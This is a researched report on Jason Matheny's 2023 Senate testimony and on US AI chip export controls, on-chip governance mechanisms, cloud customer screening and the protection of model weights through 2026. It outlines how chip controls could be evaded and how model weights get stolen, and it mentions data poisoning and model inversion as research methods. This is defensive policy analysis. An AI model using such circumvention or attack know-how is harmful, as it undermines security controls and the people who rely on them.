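# Jason Matheny's April 2023 Senate testimony on AI and national security

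## The April 2023 hearing and what Matheny proposed

On 19 April 2023 Jason Matheny, the president of the RAND Corporation, told a US Senate subcommittee how the Defense Department could keep advances in artificial intelligence from harming national security. RAND published his three-page written statement as *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In it he asked for export controls on AI chips, a requirement that companies tell the government about very large AI projects, checks on cloud-computing firms' customers, protection of AI models against theft, and research on safer chips and better tests. Some of these ideas later entered federal policy, though it is unclear whether he influenced their adoption.

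RAND is a nonprofit that has done research for US national security since the 1940s. It manages four federally funded research centres, three for the Defense Department and one for the Department of Homeland Security. Before taking over RAND, Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for the intelligence services, and served as assistant director of national intelligence. He also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress set up to advise on AI and defence. The Senate's intelligence committee appointed him, as he said in *Jason Matheny Statement to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*. He then worked in the White House, at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

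Congress was in a hurry to understand AI that spring. At the time of the hearing, OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had been out for less than five months, and the Commerce Department had been restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China for six. Four weeks before the hearing, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop work on their most powerful systems for six months. FCW's report on the hearing, *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn*, noted that Elon Musk had signed the letter. All three witnesses opposed a pause.

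Matheny's proposals depend on how companies make AI models. In a training run, a developer processes an enormous quantity of data on specialised chips, often thousands of them, for weeks or months. The computing power this takes is called compute and can be counted in chips or in arithmetic operations. The run produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers called parameters. Whoever has a copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it. A government that wants to keep a model out of certain hands can therefore act before training, when the developer still needs scarce chips, or afterwards, when the weights are a file that somebody could steal.

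### Four difficulties and four sets of actions

Matheny gave four reasons why AI is difficult for security agencies. Commercial companies drive the technology, often outside the arrangements that govern defence. It advances faster than government can write policy or reorganise. The people able to assess it mostly work in the private sector and have seldom worked on national security. And AI has no "conventional intelligence signatures" that separate harmless use from malicious use. In a satellite photograph, for example, a data centre training a model for chemists looks much like one training a model for weapons designers.

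A good part of his list follows from that last difficulty. If nobody can tell from outside what a cluster of chips is doing, the government can ask the owner, or make the seller ask the customer, or build a check into the chip. In the order of the written text, he proposed that the Defense Department:

1. Keep its cybersecurity strategies, and the "red teams" that attack its own systems to find weaknesses, up to date with AI, including AI that could develop cyber weapons automatically.
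2. Keep advanced AI away from "bad actors":
   - hold to strong export controls on leading AI chips and the equipment for making them, but license harmless uses of chips that the seller's side could slow down remotely;
   - use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models, with suggested thresholds of 1,000 AI chips, 10²⁷ bit operations and 100 billion parameters;
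   - write into contracts with cloud providers a duty of know-your-customer screening, meaning a check on who each customer is before that customer trains a large model;
   - write the same duty into contracts with AI developers, along with strong cybersecurity against the theft of large models.
3. Work with the intelligence services to learn far more about the companies and agencies behind AI in adversary states, through agreements with allies, universities and firms, and by bringing AI experts from industry into government for short or part-time spells.
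4. Pay for "moon shots" in AI security:
   - on-chip controls that would stop anyone from developing a large model without safeguards;
   - widely applicable ways to evaluate the security and safety of AI systems before release.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct industry for national defence, for instance by putting military orders ahead of civilian ones, and lets the government demand information from companies. In his statement, Matheny asked only for information, which is a much narrower use of the act than directing industry. In February 2026, the Pentagon was in dispute with the AI company Anthropic over how the military could use its model Claude. Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026) reported that the department might invoke the act to make the company tailor the model to military needs.

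Matheny delivered the statement aloud almost as written, according to the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). But he left out the numbers and spoke only of clusters, runs and models "above a certain size". The written text introduces the figures with "e.g.", so he seems to have meant them as examples rather than a finished rule.

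He described all this as action the Defense Department could take, but the Commerce Department administers the export controls on chips, and the Pentagon can only advise and press. The statement also cites little evidence. Three of its notes cite sources, one of them an earlier RAND report, for his remarks that the United States leads in AI, that China wants to be the main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and that China and Russia are developing military AI. None of them bears on whether a reporting rule or a chip control would work. That is ordinary for a few minutes of testimony, and RAND's note on the first page separates such testimony from its research publications, but the case for each measure has to come from elsewhere.

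### What he had told Congress in February and March

Matheny reused much of the text from earlier testimony. He had testified to the House Intelligence Committee on 28 February about AI and synthetic biology, and to the Senate Homeland Security Committee on 8 March about AI alone, in the statement *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023). The four reasons appear in all three statements with small changes of wording. In April he shortened the last one, leaving out his March point that with AI there is no sure way to tell deliberate misuse from accidents, or to say who was responsible.

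| Subject | 28 February | 8 March | 19 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on foreign AI | Much more collection, plus national assessments | Much more collection | Much more collection, plus assessments |
| Experts from industry | Security clearances for hundreds | Clearances and short federal posts | Short or part-time federal posts |
| Cyber red teams | Nothing | Keep up with AI | Keep up with AI |
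| Chips and compute | Nothing | Consider tracking the hardware | Export controls, compulsory reports, on-chip controls |
| Government contracts | Nothing | Safety and security terms for AI that agencies buy | Customer screening, protection against theft |
| Biology | Half the subject | More money for biodefence | Nothing in writing |

April's third item mostly repeats material from February, including the phrase about foreign "supply chains of tools, material, and talent". The first repeats an item from March but names a different department and adds the example of automated cyber weapons. Almost all the new material is in the second and fourth items. On hardware, Matheny had only asked senators six weeks earlier to "consider" requirements for tracking where powerful computers go and what people use them for. In April he named a statute and proposed specific numbers for it.

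In March, Matheny had already wanted federal agencies to require safety and security measures in the AI systems they bought or built. The contract clauses he proposed in April would reach beyond the government's own systems. A cloud company that wanted Pentagon contracts would have to screen every customer who wanted to train a large model, even if the military had no part in the work. Under questioning, Matheny defended this as an extension of "the common rule" in federal contracts, presumably meaning the Common Rule, the federal policy that protects people who take part in research. His point was that Washington already uses its money to set conditions of this kind.

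Matheny did not say why his proposals hardened between March and April. OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model, six days after the March hearing, and the pause letter came out the week after that. But he was also speaking to a different audience, one that oversees a department with enormous contracts to award. The change of audience may also explain why his written statement no longer mentioned biology. In his first answer of the morning, though, he listed biological weapons alongside cyber weapons and mass disinformation as grave risks, and he went beyond his written proposals by calling for a licensing regime.

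### The other witnesses

The senators largely wanted to hear how the military could adopt AI faster. Joe Manchin of West Virginia, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, opened by saying the United States had to integrate key technologies faster than its adversaries. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells software to the armed forces, proposed ways to do this. In *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity*, Sankar (2023) called for more "field-to-learn" programmes, in which soldiers get an AI tool early and engineers improve it while they use it. He had visited Ukraine in February and seen its forces adopt new software in days or weeks, where the Pentagon might need years. He wanted the department to buy commercial AI instead of building its own, and complained at the hearing that nobody could yet use a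 leading language model on a secret network.

Sankar worried that the Pentagon would be too slow, while Matheny worried that American technology would end up in the wrong hands. The Pentagon can act on both concerns, but the remedies partly conflict. Sankar also wanted Congress to lower the barriers that keep innovative firms out of defence work, and nobody at the hearing pointed out that contracts obliging suppliers to screen all their customers and harden their security would add another barrier, especially for small firms.

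Josh Lospinoso ran Shift5, a company that collects and analyses data from vehicles and weapons. In *Testimony by Dr. Josh Lospinoso to the Senate Armed Services Committee*, he claimed that most major weapon systems are not ready for AI, because the military does not gather the data they produce, and that the military cannot defend those systems against hackers without AI. Ships, aircraft and satellites contain dozens or hundreds of small computers, he wrote, which engineers designed to trust every message they receive. Most of the data goes unrecorded. In some cases, he told the senators, the contractor restricts access to it to sell more products. Like Sankar, he was recommending that the government buy the kind of product his company makes, though he could also cite a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that found weapons badly exposed to cyberattack.

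Lospinoso came closest to disputing Matheny's programme. He said that once researchers publish the ideas behind an algorithm, the knowledge spreads, and guarding models only delays adversaries. In his view, the lasting American advantage would be data that adversaries do not have. Matheny had granted part of this a few minutes earlier, when he agreed that the US military collects more useful data than any other and wastes much of it. But he compared AI to a stool whose legs are data, algorithms and compute, with talent as the floor, and would not rank data above the rest. The disagreement matters for nearly everything in Matheny's second item, since controls on chips and precautions against theft are less useful if they delay adversaries only briefly.

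### Where to spend, and what Manchin asked for

Gary Peters of Michigan, who had chaired the March hearing, asked each witness for one or two priorities for government investment. Sankar said the department should get on with using AI, and Lospinoso said it should secure its weapons. Matheny noted that private investors were already putting large sums into AI and argued that the government should therefore invest only where the market fails or where it alone has the authority to act.

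He put talent near the top. He said the United States can attract scientists and engineers from all over the world, "but we often don't let them stay", while it competes with a country he put at four and a half times its size that produces more PhDs. His written statement does not mention immigration. After talent came cybersecurity requirements for the leading AI laboratories, then export controls on chips. These three priorities are mostly matters of law rather than investments in the usual sense. Only the fourth, federal research, needs a large budget. Some of the money would go to AI security and safety, which he expected companies to neglect. Some would go to breaking other countries' models, which was also not on his written list. The methods he named were inputs designed to make a model fail, the poisoning of training data, and "model inversion", in which an attacker works backwards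 from a model's answers to the data behind it.

RAND later published a short edited version of his remarks, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It keeps the fear of theft, the four priorities and the attacks on foreign models. It omits the reporting rule, customer screening and licensing, and cuts the words "AI security and safety" from the passage on research. In the press, FCW focused on the need for new rules. Delaney, in *For US to keep military edge over China and Russia*, led with weapons data and foreign students, and mentioned the Defense Production Act further down.

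Manchin wanted proposals he could turn into law. He regretted that Congress had let the internet develop without rules, and he asked the witnesses to "put a little team together" and send their ideas within 30 to 60 days, by 18 June at the latest. He repeated the request as he left. The session was thinly attended, and MeriTalk counted four of the subcommittee's nine members asking questions.

There is no public sign that the witnesses ever sent anything. The official hearing page, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To receive testimony on the state of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2023), has only the three statements and the transcript, although a private letter to the senators' staff would not appear there. In July the Senate added four AI provisions to its annual defence bill. DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers pass AI ‘Group of Four’ amendments package in Senate NDAA* describes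 them as covering rewards for outsiders who find flaws in the Pentagon's AI, a study of weaknesses in military AI, and new reports. None would have required companies to report training runs or screen customers.

On 3 October, Manchin and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, the subcommittee's senior Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 3004* (2023). Its stated purposes were to settle who controls the Defense Department's data and to create a governing council for the department's chief AI officer. Inside Defense reported that the officer would gain the power to own any data the department collects, and that the two senators had backed similar language before. The bill was much closer to Lospinoso's complaint than to anything on Matheny's list. It also matched what Manchin had said in his opening remarks at the hearing, before any witness spoke, that data from Defense Department missions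 belongs to the Pentagon.

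## Keeping advanced chips from adversaries

In the edited version of his remarks that RAND published, Matheny said that a dangerous AI model in hostile hands would most likely have been stolen from the United States or built with American chips and chipmaking technology. Washington has some power over the second route because very few companies make what it requires.

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability of their time. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The United States claims authority even over chips made abroad because the designs, factories and machines all use American technology. Under its export controls, sellers must get a licence from the Commerce Department before shipping listed goods to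 listed places. A country that can buy neither the chips nor the machines has to build the whole supply chain itself, which takes years.

Matheny's stated aim is to "prevent" bad actors from having advanced AI. A licence requirement can probably only delay them, because training keeps getting cheaper. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), Fist told a House subcommittee that the cost of developing a model of fixed ability falls by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current models in about 20 months. The delay would be shorter if the country found compute elsewhere or cut its training costs faster than the trend.

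Matheny's proposals covered the sale of chips, controls inside them, and their rental through the cloud, where no chip crosses a border.

### Export rules from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set limits on how fast chips going to China could calculate and how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making chips for China that exchanged data more slowly, according to Lincoln Daily News' 2023 article *U.S. lawmakers urge Biden administration to tighten AI chip export rules*. These chips still calculated fast enough to be useful for building AI.

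The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap a year later. It dropped the limit on connections and relied mainly on a score called total processing performance, which is the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2022, scores about 15,800. The rule also covered Chinese-owned companies outside China. Nvidia then designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, which has a low score but fast memory, making it better suited to running models than to training them. In December 2024, the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the controls on chip-making equipment, including some made abroad.

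In its last days, the Biden administration tried to extend chip controls to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips and also restricted the weights of some advanced closed models. Industry and several allies protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally repeal it.

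Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told the Senate Banking Committee that the restriction on Chinese-owned companies abroad had become part of the Diffusion Rule, so when enforcement stopped, a subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips on sale. Feith, who is at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, and argues for tighter controls, called this a "loophole". Commerce disagreed that the restriction had lapsed. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, its Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reasoned that the restriction was older than the Diffusion Rule and had applied all along. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity.

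Policy on direct sales to China also changed direction more than once. In April 2025 Commerce began requiring licences for the H20, and Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). In July the administration let the sales resume. In December President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could also buy the far stronger H200, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. The resulting rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced presumed refusal with case-by-case review, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. Democratic senators objected that the chips could help China's military and its hackers, Newsday reported. Yet no H200 had reached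 China by April 2026, and Feith suspected that Beijing's reluctance was as much a cause as American strictness.

In November 2026 a scandal changed the politics of chip controls. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that it involved allegations about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Much of the questioning in Congress concerned Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. Jensen Huang told lawmakers of his "firm belief" that Nvidia had broken no US law, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing* (Combs, 2026). In *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority complained that he could not recall how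 many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made on the buyer.

Commerce issued a new rule in the middle of the affair, effective on 19 November. The law firm's summary in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) shows that it finally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, and added restrictions that few in the industry expected. Together with the January rule, it leaves this position in early December 2026:

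| Transaction | Rule |
|---|---|
| H200 chips to approved customers in China | Case-by-case licence, plus the 25% fee |
| Blackwell chips and their successor, Rubin, to China | Outside the January opening |
| Advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company in any country | Licence |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Licence, with an exception for buyers with US headquarters |
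| Advanced chips for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies | Licence, wherever the data centre stands |

Congress may soon write part of this into law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three export bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Matheny asked for "strong" controls on leading chips, and this ban would qualify, though the H200 is only one generation older than Blackwell.

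### Controls inside the chip

Matheny described two uses for features built into chips. Remote throttling would let Commerce approve a sale it might otherwise refuse, since someone could slow the chips down if the buyer misused them. His much more ambitious "moon shot" was to block the training of large models without safeguards. A chip multiplies tables of numbers, and the arithmetic looks much the same whether or not the model has safeguards. The chip would therefore have to enforce a judgement that people had made elsewhere, for instance by running very large jobs only for developers with a permit.

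In January 2024, researchers at two think tanks published studies of how this might work. At RAND, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues examined two designs in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, with the idea that Commerce could exempt chips that had them from export controls. At the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* that phones and some data-centre chips already contained much of the necessary technology. They warned that manufacturers would have to make it much more secure, because a smuggler's customer would have physical access to the chip and unlimited time to tamper with it.

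The simplest feature is a location check. The chip holds a secret key. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and sends back. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler cannot speed up the reply, which makes it hard to pass off a chip in Shenzhen as one in Kuala Lumpur. The smuggler could instead extract the key and install it in another machine in Kuala Lumpur, or just disconnect the chip from the internet, though the missing replies would give the seller a reason to send an inspector. A location check also does not stop a data centre in Malaysia from keeping its chips where it promised and renting them to a Chinese company.

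RAND has two designs for usage limits. In the first, the chip counts its own work and stops when it has used up an allowance, until the owner loads a new licence signed by the manufacturer. An attacker could try to reset the counter, disturb the chip's power supply while it checks the licence, or steal the manufacturer's signing key. In the second, a chip can exchange data at full speed only with a small, fixed group of neighbours, enough for a business to run a model but too few for a frontier training run. Developers could try to get round this by splitting a training run among many small groups with slow links between them. The slow links would make training take longer, though researchers keep finding ways to reduce the delay.

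Remote throttling and remote disabling need a command from outside the chip, so the obvious way to defeat them is to block that command. Designers can instead make the chip slow down unless it keeps receiving signed permission. But anyone who stole the signing key could then remove the limits on every smuggled chip or shut down the chips of every legitimate customer.

Nvidia objects that any such feature creates a security hole for attackers. Its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", the company said in August 2025, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say so, since foreign customers who suspect that the US government can switch off their hardware have a good reason to buy from someone else. Days before the statement, China's internet regulator had summoned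 Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, the chip that Washington had only just allowed it to sell again.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would mandate location tracking for AI chips. Supporters say tracking would let companies sell chips to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia without fear that they would end up in China, and some companies deny that it would hurt American sales, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. That answers Nvidia's objection fairly well for a feature that can only report where a chip is, but not for the remote throttling Matheny asked for. Nvidia says its chips have no switch for remote throttling, so the Commerce Department has had no such feature on which to base the licence he proposed. For the H200, the department relies on tests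 and paperwork instead.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In private, Nvidia seems to have thought tracking was feasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, recalled its representatives' reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account.

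The bill may not change the chips much, because as drafted it would accept inspections of the buyer's premises or written assurances from companies as well as electronic checks. An amendment by Huizenga (2026) would first have Commerce assess which mechanisms could reliably detect diversion. In July, Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) named the Chip Security Act as one of three bills bound for the Senate's defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chip-making equipment. These are probably the three that Scott approved in December. Meanwhile, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would itself require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

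### Screening cloud customers

Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced chips may still be able to rent them. Feith listed Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Ashburn, Virginia, as places where Chinese companies do this. Matheny proposed a clause in Pentagon contracts that would require cloud providers to screen all customers who train large models.

The clause could have covered much of the American market through a few contracts, without a new law, because in December 2022 the Pentagon had chosen Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a cloud programme worth up to $9 billion. It would not have affected a data centre in Malaysia whose owner never sells to the Pentagon. A provider can also see how many chips a customer uses, and for how long, more easily than it can identify who is behind a shell company.

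The Biden administration preferred regulation. Its broad AI order of October 2023, Executive Order 14110, told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models that could assist cyberattacks. In January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would also have made the companies verify foreign customers' identities. The rule would have covered more providers than Matheny's clause but fewer customers, because it exempted Americans. Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026 Feith told senators that remote access "remains unaddressed".

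The Remote Access Security Act would extend export-control law to renting remote access to chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in April 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls* (2025), and it was still pending in November 2026. It was not one of the three bills on the July list.

Commerce has since used existing law to reach many of the same rentals, by controlling the sale of chips to the companies that rent them out. The H200 rule of January 2026 requires exporters to give Commerce lists of intended remote users in China and seven other places and to verify know-your-customer checks, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The stricter November rule requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese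 companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance, counted across a single site or several linked ones. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future purchases. Oddly, the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

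Twelve million points is about 760 H100s, a little below the 1,000-chip threshold at which Matheny suggested companies should report a cluster. Fist estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek would have needed about 2,000 chips for three months to train V3, its main model of late 2024. With 760 chips of the same speed, the run would take about eight months. The limit would therefore slow such a run but not prevent it, and a company could still try to rent from several unconnected data centres. Whether the limit applies also depends on what the seller "knows", which gives chip companies a reason to ask about their customers' customers, but may give some a reason not to.

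### Whether the controls slowed China

The strongest evidence that the controls have hurt China concerns hardware. Feith cited analyses that found Nvidia's leading chips to be five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main AI chip designer. He also cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, Fist's think tank, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million for the United States. Both figures come from people who favour controls, but even if Huawei made five times as many, China would still be far behind. The restrictions on chipmaking machines probably matter most here. Since 2019 Washington has worked with the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of China, although Chinese factories still buy large quantities of other equipment from Dutch and Japanese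 firms.

Smuggling has made up some of the shortage. Feith gave an estimate of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of about 660,000, or a third of China's compute. The true number is very uncertain, since the top of the range is more than five times the bottom. The Super Micro case alone involves an alleged $2.5 billion scheme. If the median is close to right, the controls fail to stop a lot of smuggling, but they also force Chinese companies to pay smugglers for chips that their American competitors can order directly.

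The shortage is much harder to see in the models. Fist put DeepSeek about eight months behind the best American models in April 2025, and the strongest Chinese models are still some months behind at the end of 2026, a smaller gap than the one in hardware would suggest. Part of the reason is that Chinese developers use smuggled and rented chips and can train on the answers of American models.

Efficiency explains some of the rest. By Fist's figures, which rely on an outside estimate for the American model, V3 took about a tenth of the compute of a comparable American model from eight months earlier. Fist considered this close to the normal trend, but a trend of fourfold reductions a year implies a reduction of only about two and a half times in eight months, so DeepSeek seems to have done a good deal better. People who think the controls backfired can point to this efficiency, since scarce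 chips gave Chinese engineers a strong reason to use them well. They can also point to the H200s that China had not taken by April. Feith himself thought that some officials in Beijing might want to force Chinese laboratories to rely on Huawei, and a protected home market would help a weaker chipmaker.

Feith replied that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without any comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance is older than the chip rules. This is a good answer to the claim that China would otherwise have been content to keep buying foreign chips, but it doesn't show that the controls had no effect on how quickly China replaced them. He also argued that Chinese complaints about compute are signs of "a policy that is biting", and DeepSeek's founder did say that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips.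 On balance, the controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by some months, and the delay is probably longer in chip manufacturing than in models. The number of months is a guess, because no one can observe how China would have progressed with unrestricted access to chips.

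## Preventing the theft of AI models

Export controls make it slow and expensive for an adversary to train a frontier model, but they do much less against an adversary who steals one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the main technical study of the problem, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A thief with a copy could therefore have generated about 12 trillion words for the price of training GPT-4.

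A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model, so theft doesn't bypass chip controls entirely. But running a useful service takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model. A thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can retrain the model to answer requests the developer taught it to refuse.

When Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri asked what kept the witnesses up at night, Matheny warned that a dangerous model would most likely be stolen or built with American technology. He was thinking of new cyber and biological weapons "for which we don't have reliable defenses". In his written testimony, the only remedy he proposed for theft was to include "strong cybersecurity requirements" in Defense Department contracts with AI developers. He did not say what the requirements should be.

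### What protection would take

Over the following year, researchers at RAND studied how AI models could be stolen, and Matheny co-authored their 2023 interim report. They interviewed more than 30 people, including government security specialists and staff at the leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a known flaw in outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, placing a spy among job applicants, and finding a forgotten copy on a badly protected server. One tool, a USB cable that gives an attacker full control of a computer, cost $180. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods, though mostly to steal other things.

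A strong defence against one method of theft does not make up for a weak defence against another, so RAND grouped defences into five security levels (SL), each including everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, limited access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, every copy tracked |
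| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights stored on an isolated network, eight independent layers |

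The hardware limits in SL4 rely on the large size of the weights file. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. At one megabit per second, the theft would take six months, which gives guards a good chance of noticing. But that connection carries only about 20,000 words a second, too few for a service with millions of users. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether a company could impose such limits without harming its product. They also disagreed about how many employees should be able to access the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most.

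In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and that some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop. The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. A few believed SL3 would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* judges that the leading companies seem to have reached roughly SL3 on RAND's scale of security levels by 2026. Lisa Thiergart, a security researcher, gave a slightly lower estimate in an undated talk, *Security*. She said most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that the most advanced perhaps had some SL4 measures. Both are outsiders' estimates, since companies do not publish their level. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) criticised one developer for promising security "generally aligned" with RAND's levels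 without specifying the measures. If the estimates are right, American models are fairly safe from criminals but still exposed to the foreign states that worried Matheny.

### Known thefts and leaks

No foreign state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model. This is weak evidence that such weights are secure, because most of the state operations that RAND's interviewees knew about had never become public.

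The known losses of model weights were leaks. In March 2023, the month before the hearing, someone posted Meta's LLaMA online after the company had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that one of its models had also leaked. Neither company could recall its model once the files were circulating.

Other incidents involved secrets or access rather than weights. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained information about the company's technology. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview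 in April 2026, when the model was on limited release. The group could use the model but is not known to have copied it. The incident shows that contract clauses have to cover a developer's own suppliers to be of much use.

### Who has to protect their models

The Pentagon could have tightened Matheny's clauses with each new contract, but they would have applied only to companies that sold AI to the military. In April 2023, that would have excluded many of the companies they were meant to cover. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, then reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. The clauses could have reached Google through its cloud business, but a laboratory that refused military work had no contract to put them in. The gap narrowed in July 2025, when the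 Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

The Pentagon's leverage is still modest. Anthropic's share prospectus reports revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months, so even the whole $200 million would be well under 1% of that. A company that finds the terms too burdensome can refuse them, and the Pentagon can also lose a supplier through a dispute. In late February 2026, after the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over military uses of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The clauses also don't apply to developers that never sell to the military.

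Since the hearing, the federal government has mostly encouraged companies to protect their models:

| Measure | Content on theft | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies promised to invest in protecting "proprietary and unreleased" weights | Nobody |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | President Biden told agencies to look for foreign threats to American AI and weak points in its supply chain | Federal agencies |
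| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The Trump administration asked agencies to help developers resist hackers and insiders, and to set standards for high-security data centres | Nobody outside government |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026, signed December 2025 | Congress told the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and put it into contracts | The Pentagon, then its contractors |
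| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights | Large developers |

Section 1513 of the defence act comes closest to what Matheny asked for. It covers theft and insider threats, and relies on procurement for enforcement. But it binds contractors only once the Pentagon has written the framework into its purchasing rules, and it does not require developers to screen their customers, which he also asked for. No public evidence connects the provision to his testimony.

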